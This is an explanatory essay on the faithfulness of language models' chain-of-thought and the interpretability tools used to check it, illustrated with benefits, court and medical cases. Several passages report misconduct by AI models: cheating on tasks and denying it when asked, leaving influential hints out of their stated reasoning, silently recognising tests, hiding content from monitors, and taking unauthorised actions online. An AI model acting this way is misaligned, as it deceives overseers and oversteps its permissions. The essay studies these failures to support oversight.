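A language model produces text in pieces about the length of a word, and each new piece depends on all the text before it. When the model writes out its reasoning first, it produces the answer from text that includes that reasoning, so this chain of thought can affect the decision. If an official asks for reasons after getting the decision, the model writes an explanation that fits the case file and the decision. This explanation is post-hoc and can't have influenced the decision, even though the same model produced both.

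A model that writes its reasoning before its answer can still give an inaccurate account of how it reached that answer. The model performs a huge number of calculations before each piece of text, and their intermediate results don't appear on the page. These calculations may favour refusing a claim before the reasoning begins, and the written reasoning may then justify the refusal on grounds other than the detail in the file that led to it. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this, since rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself favour accurate explanations of them.

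The reasons a model gives after answering can be false, even about what it has just done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most did not acknowledge it when asked.

The official may not see the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what AI companies promised in their documentation in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic could supply the full text or a summary written by a model, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default. A judge who reads a summary has to ask both whether it matches the reasoning and whether the reasoning matches what the model computed.

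### Planting a hint

Nobody can list everything that influenced a language model's answer, so researchers usually test its reasoning by adding an influence of their own:

1. They give the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

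Suppose a benefits office pays only people with savings below 16,000. A claimant has 15,200 in the bank and a car worth 3,000, which the rules don't count. Given her file, a language model writes that the car is exempt and approves the claim. The office then adds a line to the file: "An experienced officer thinks this claim should be refused." The model now writes that her assets come to 18,200, which is over the limit, and refuses the claim. The officer's opinion is the only change to the file, but it doesn't appear in the model's reasoning.

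The office repeats this with 200 files that the model originally approved, and gets these invented results:

| | Reasoning mentions the officer | Reasoning doesn't mention the officer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer switches to refusal | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Answer stays the same | 28 | 132 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The usual measure covers only the answers that switched. The reasoning disclosed the hint in 12 of those 40 cases, or 30 percent. Counting all 200 files would give 20 percent, but that figure is harder to interpret because when the answer stays the same, the officer's opinion may have had no effect, and reasoning that leaves it out may be faithful.

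Language models often choose words partly at random, so an answer can also change by chance. To avoid this, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, mostly set their models to always pick the most probable next piece of text. An office that can't control this setting would have to run each file several times with the hint and several times without it.

### How often the reasoning leaves out the hint

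Miles Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023, showing that features of a question could systematically change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Researchers have since planted many kinds of hints, including worked examples in which the correct answer is always the same letter and opinions attributed to experts.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, they gave multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and gave separate copies the same questions with hints to wrong answers, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that Claude's reasoning disclosed the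 hints it used 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 percent. Both disclosed hints more often than older models without this training from the same companies.

Zaman and Srivastava found even less disclosure in small models that anyone can download. At least 80 percent of the switched answers came with reasoning that left out the hint. The exact figure is uncertain because they used another language model to detect mentions of the hint. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it caught only 31 percent of the actual mentions.

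*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The questions came from exams in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. With ordinary instructions, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7 percent. The rate ranged from 2 percent for GPT-5.2 to 48.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding a Qwen model that reached 57.1 percent in far fewer trials. These percentages include trials in which the hint may have had no effect, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

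Mehta then asked each model whether it had noticed a hint, and 99.4 percent of the replies said yes. Mehta concludes that models see the information and choose not to report it. The replies can't show that, because the hint was still in the conversation and a model could have found it when asked, even if it hadn't noticed it during the first answer.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 percent, but also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow the hints. In 220 trials without a hint, the models reported one 68.2 percent of the time.

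A benefits office that used this instruction would get mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 files contain an improper suggestion. Even if the model reported all 50, it would also report one in 0.682 × 950 ≈ 648 of the files that contain none, so only about one report in fourteen would be correct.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test to criticise it. They argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything a large network computes. In their view, the test measures whether a model reports one known influence, and the rest of the model's reasoning may still match what it computed.

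Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

- x is the original question, and x_h is the question with the hint.
- c is the reasoning that the model wrote for the original question, and c_h is what it wrote for the hinted one.
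- p is the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer.

In the benefits case, suppose the model has a 10 percent probability of refusing the claim when given the original file and reasoning. Adding the officer's opinion to the file while keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 30 percent, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Keeping the original file but substituting the reasoning that counts the car raises it to 60 percent, an indirect effect of 50 points. The reasoning about the car would then push the model substantially towards refusal, even without the officer's opinion.

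Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint significantly affected answers through the reasoning in all the small models they tested, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor. They also replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20 percent of the answers that the hint test had labelled unfaithful, so the reasoning had affected those answers too.

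A further test is less convincing. They produced many samples of reasoning for each question, kept the *n* samples that switched to the hinted answer, and counted the number *c* that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* samples mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. If 2 of 20 samples mention the officer, the chance is 10 percent with one sample, 45 percent with five and 76 percent with ten. For one model, the figure for the professor hint came close to 90 percent with 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava take such increases as a sign that the reasoning was only incomplete. They point out that other hints hardly rose at all, which they think random disclosure can't explain. But hints that the reasoning almost never mentions would give a nearly flat line in any case, and a claimant receives one letter, not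 sixteen.

They are right that omitting a hint doesn't make everything else in the reasoning false, but the distinction may not help the claimant much. If the officer's opinion led the model to count her car, a letter that mentions only the car hides her best ground for complaining about the procedure.

### Solving problems without writing them down

Written reasoning would matter less if a model could do the same work without it. AISI has tracked this ability by giving models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

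According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its working, solve mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models managed only problems estimated to take about six minutes.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Readers can therefore rely less on a model being unable to control what it writes in its reasoning. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

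Researchers at OpenAI looked for the causes of both changes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models could solve more without writing when they had lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ ]

Here N is the number of pieces in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it ½ has a perplexity of 2. Developers want lower perplexity because it generally means a more capable model, so this loss of visible reasoning is a side effect of ordinary progress. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same link and wants all leading companies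 to publish their figures.

Some changes to a model's architecture improved its ability to reason without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. These findings are more worrying than those of OpenAI, which reported in March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and became worse at it with more training after the initial stage. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a reader can follow a model, but they expect reading a model's reasoning to become a less reliable check as models improve.

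In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that written reasoning was a new but fragile opportunity to oversee AI. They asked developers to report losses of visible reasoning, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adding that safety researchers were now saying OpenAI's own model reasoned less in visible text.

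### When written reasoning is informative

None of this makes written reasoning worthless. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour better than one that saw only its actions. They scored monitors by multiplying two rates:

score = share of bad cases caught × share of good cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad cases and clears 80 percent of the good ones scores 0.72. One that always raises an alarm scores zero because it never clears a good case, even though it catches every bad one. The leading models tested were generally, though not perfectly, possible to monitor, and longer reasoning usually made monitoring easier.

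Written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. Suppose an office tests a model on 100 old claims that require adding up a year of irregular earnings. The model gets 95 right when it writes out the sums, but only 30 when it has to answer immediately. The sums must then be contributing to most of the correct answers, so an official who checks them is checking work that affected the results. If the model gets 94 right without writing anything out, the sums may have little to do with its answers.

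The AISI findings make this test more important because models need written working for fewer and fewer tasks. A routine benefits claim may well take an official less than 40 minutes, although skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to casework. The office would have to test the model on its own claims and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

Developers may be able to recover some lost monitorability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the answer, meaning how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer. If approval and refusal are equally likely, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is then one bit if the reasoning always reveals the answer and zero if the reader still has to guess.

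The method improved three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In other models, it helped monitors predict unsafe answers. But reasoning can score the full bit and still be incomplete. For example, "Her assets are over the limit" predicts a refusal perfectly, even if the model counted the car because of the officer's opinion.

### What a judge, a doctor or a benefits office can check

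An official can check many written reasons without knowing whether they are faithful. Anyone who reads the savings rules will see that the claimant's car doesn't count, so she can win her appeal without learning about the officer's opinion. A judge can look up the cases a model cites and decide whether the argument follows from them. If the argument is sound, it supports the ruling whatever produced it, which is roughly the kind of justification Górski wants.

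Checking a model's explanation works less well when the rules leave room for judgement. Suppose the law allows a sentence of two to four years, and the file includes the prosecutor's request for four. A model could write a respectable argument for either two years or four, and checking that argument wouldn't reveal whether the request had changed the model's answer. Spamann and Klöhn found the same weakness in human judges, using what was in effect a planted-hint test.

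A court that uses a language model to recommend sentences can delete the prosecutor's request from the input and rerun the case several times. If the recommended sentence drops from four years to three in most runs, the judge knows that the request affected the recommendation, even if the model's stated reasoning never mentioned it. She still has to decide whether it should have. The test requires no access to the inside of the model, though researchers can sometimes find evidence there too.

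If a referral letter says "probable pneumonia" and a language model agrees, the model's explanation may discuss only the fever and the X-ray report. The doctor might mistake this for an independent second opinion when the model has largely followed the letter. She would learn more by running the case again without the suggested diagnosis than by asking the model whether the letter influenced it. If the answer changed, that would show the model's agreement wasn't independent, but not that the model was wrong to use the letter, since the colleague who wrote it may have examined the patient.

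A benefits office handles enough cases to test its model systematically. It could add an irrelevant opinion to several hundred old files and count how many decisions change. It could also test the reasons given in its letters by changing the fact cited in a letter and running the file again. If a letter cites a claimant's car as the reason for refusal, but the model still refuses her after the office removes the car from the file, the car can't be the whole reason, and the office shouldn't send a letter that presents it as the whole reason.

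These tests cost little compared with an appeal, but they catch only influences that someone thinks to look for. An office that tests for officers' opinions may never discover that the model treats claimants with foreign names more harshly. The tests also require access to the version of the model that made the decision. A claimant may appeal months after a refusal, and if the supplier has withdrawn that version by then, the letter may be the only account left of how the model decided. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues against making AI more capable if that makes it less open to scrutiny. A public body can apply this principle in its contracts, for example by requiring access to old versions.

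## Tracing the computation inside a language model

Rerunning a claimant's file without an officer's comment can show that the comment affected the answer, but only if somebody already suspects that it did. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for the parts and connections inside the model that produced the answer. One of their clearest results concerns a simple arithmetic problem.

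Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the calculation and found that the model had used a different method.

### Two paths to 95

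The model worked along two paths at the same time, neither of which involved carrying a 1. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model's account of how it added was wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, and it learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights produced correct answers.

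The school method justifies the answer, because anyone who follows it will find that 95 is right. But the model used a different method, which matters to someone trying to predict its mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, while a model that estimates the sum at 101 instead of 92 might answer 105, the closest number ending in 5. Someone who believed the model's explanation would have no reason to look for the second mistake.

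### How the tracing works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. In each layer, a part called attention moves information between words, and units called neurons process the information at each word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they followed a calculation through these layers:

1. They learn features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network to reproduce the neurons' work with a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. For Haiku they used 30 million. They name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
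2. They build a replacement model, which has the features in place of the neurons.
3. They correct the replacement for one prompt. They copy the original model's attention and add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
4. They draw a graph of how strongly each active feature influenced later ones and the answer. They then remove the weakest influences and group similar features by hand.
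5. They alter a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the first step, training minimises

Σ (ŷ − y)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

- y is the output of the neurons in one layer, and ŷ is the features' attempt to reproduce it.
- λ sets the price of using more features. A higher price makes the graph easier to read but the copy less accurate.

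In the fourth step, the influence of one feature on another is

influence of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active feature s is, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t. Suppose the feature for "6 plus 9" switches on when its inputs add up to more than 1.5:

| Input | Activity | Connection | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number ends in 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A number ends in 9 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
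| Total | | | 2.2 |

The total is above 1.5, so the feature is on. If researchers reverse the first input's activity to −2, its influence becomes −1.0 and the total falls to 0.2. The graph predicts that the "6 plus 9" feature will then switch off, and that the last digit of the answer may change.

### Altering a feature to test the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the addition graph by reversing groups of features inside Haiku while it worked on 36 + 59:

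| Features reversed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| A number ends in 6 | 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | 91 |
| "6 plus 9" | Spread over a range of about 5 |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The 98 fits the idea that the model added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit, but the same logic predicts 92 for the next result, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, and the model gave a different answer. The 98 is also consistent with carrying, because 39 + 59 is 98 by the school method.

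Reversing the last-digit features left the "near 92" features mostly intact, and reversing the size features did not change the last-digit path. This independence is the better evidence that the model does not use the school method, in which the tens depend on what the ones carry over.

Intervention is stronger evidence than correlation because many features accompany an answer without determining it. Some are active on any sum, so they would be present at every correct answer, but they don't explain why the model answered 95 rather than 85. Changing a feature while keeping the prompt fixed can show whether it affects the answer, much as a trial can show what hospital records could not about asthma and pneumonia.

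Tracing can also uncover unexpected causes. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" features were active when Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced these features with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

These interventions are imprecise, however. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together, tried different layers and used the layer where this had the largest effect. Reversing a feature may also put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

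### A medical question

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances. The case never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but features for it were active, and their input came mainly from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits bile disorders, its other candidate diagnosis.

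A doctor could use this, because it shows which findings drove the suggestion. In a second case, a man had breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku sensibly suggested asking about chest pain and gave orderly clinical reasons. The features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, contributed to the suggestion, but they received only weak input from any of his symptoms, so the graph didn't fully explain where the question came from. Lindsey and colleagues chose textbook cases and say their tools don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

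### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even in those cases, they explained only a small part of what the model did.

The replacement model is also a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues' most accurate one, built for a small test model, predicted the same next piece of text as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. For Haiku, the features' reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. The error nodes correct for these differences on the prompt under study, so the corrected copy always gives the same answer as the original there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), another tracing study, describes the corrected copy as identical to the original "but only on the given input". A matching answer is therefore no evidence that the graph is faithful,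 and a graph of one claimant's file may be of little use in explaining how the model handles the next claimant's.

Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness by making the same changes in the copy and the original and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph can be convincing without being faithful, just as a saliency map can still look right after someone has scrambled the model.

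Some graphs explain almost nothing. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, but the graph showed little more than a feature for text following "(B)" leading to the answer "B". The important computation happened in the attention, which the method copied without explaining. In another case, Haiku refused a disguised request for a program to steal passwords, and nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

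In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of the gap by adding attention to the graphs. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied 129 two-choice questions that Haiku had answered perfectly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. Reversing a single feature linked to refusal raised it to 93 percent. The result is preliminary, but a user who saw only the wrong answers might have thought Haiku didn't know the right ones.

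Labour is another obstacle. A trained analyst can usually understand a successful graph in one or two hours, not counting the tests that follow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while a benefits file can run to thousands. At two hours each, 1,000 short prompts would take one analyst about a year and, if a quarter of them worked, would yield 250 usable accounts.

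### Turning internal activity into sentences

Tracing has spread to other models and uses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that processes images as well as text, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected parts of a model's written reasoning to find places where the text differs from the computation.

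Anthropic has also developed a tool that needs less expertise to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first takes the numbers inside the model at one point in a text and describes them in words. The second sees only the words and tries to recover the numbers. They measure success as

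share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. The tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true. One quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the prompt, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to detect. The tool is itself a language model that writes plausible paragraphs, so it has the problem it is supposed to solve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. In one check, they edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted it back into numbers and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

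Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Its 2026 paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code. In 16 percent of cases, the tool's descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure for real conversations was below 1 percent. This is a concern for anyone who prefers testing a model to explaining it, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

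In another exercise, AI agents acting as auditors had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The tool raised their success rate from less than 3 percent to between 12 and 15 percent, but they still usually missed the motive.

The tool was more successful with an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken slight cues in one message as signs that the writer's first language was Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka", an obvious possible cue, with "champagne". They eventually found faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

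### Doubts about learned features

Laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from complete reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His reasons include that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that investigators increasingly need to know why a model misbehaved.

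Some researchers now question the first step of tracing, the use of learned features, which were adopted because individual neurons seemed too muddled to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the original evidence for this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this view on a 35-billion-parameter model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activity in the part of the model they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Short written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

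In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so reading one neuron at a time won't explain an answer.

If these researchers are right, analysts could study the original model directly, without a replacement model and its error nodes. This would remove one of the main objections to using a traced graph as evidence. But a court would also learn that experts still disagree about which units to trace.

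### Whether a model can report its own states

Despite the addition example, there is some evidence that models can sometimes describe what happens inside them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work by Jack Lindsey in which researchers added numbers representing a concept to a model's internal activity, and the model could sometimes identify the concept. This is better evidence than a model's ordinary explanation of itself, because the researchers knew which concept they had added.

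But naming a planted concept falls far short of describing how two paths combined to produce 95. Reports that are only sometimes accurate are also not good enough for a letter to a claimant, who would have no way of knowing whether hers was accurate.

### What a court, hospital or regulator would need

The uses described so far are by researchers and by companies examining their own models, and none involves a decision about a particular claimant, patient or defendant. An incident in 2026 shows how internal evidence might begin to reach a public body. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) promised an in-depth analysis and announced plans for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.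 Lindsey lists the incident among those his team has invested in investigating. The developer, rather than the government institute, examined the model's internals.

Access is therefore the first difficulty. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models whose weights anyone can download, and according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since built their own versions. A court's expert could use these on an open model but would need the owner's cooperation to trace a commercial one. Independence is another difficulty. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR relied only on the company's report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but a judge would be unlikely to accept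 those terms from one side in a lawsuit. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets, in which the company gives the disputed material to the court, would suit this evidence better.

The result would also have to be repeatable. Two experts could group the same graph's features differently, since they do much of the grouping by hand. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the total ends in 5", even though addition is unusually easy to study because they could check every two-digit sum. In a benefits case, an expert might label a feature "foreign name" when it responds to any unusual spelling. Labeling it "unusual spelling" could lead to a different legal conclusion.

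Agreed standards would have to include an error rate. A regulator could take 200 old files, add an officer's comment to half of them, and ask analysts to identify, using only the internal evidence, which decisions the comment had changed. Rerunning those files without the comment would show which decisions it had actually changed, so the regulator could count misses and false alarms. Until somebody runs such a test, a graph that shows no problem deserves little weight. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem, this would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed something. For the same reason, a bank couldn't prove that race played no part in a refusal by producing a graph with no features for race.

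Finally, somebody has to turn the finding into a reason that a person can contest. A claimant can do much more with a statement that an officer's comment contributed to the refusal, and that the system approved her claim without it, than with a graph of several hundred features. In this case, the office could get the same evidence with less work by deleting the comment and running the file again, and a judge would find that test easier to follow.

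Internal evidence is more valuable when the file doesn't state the factor that may have influenced the decision. Suppose a model infers from a claimant's phrasing that she is foreign, as Opus 4.6 seemed to do with someone it took to be Russian, and treats her more harshly as a result. Her file doesn't mention her nationality, so nobody would think to test its effect by deleting it. If internal evidence raised this suspicion, the office could rewrite her statement in more idiomatic English without changing any facts and see whether the decision changed.
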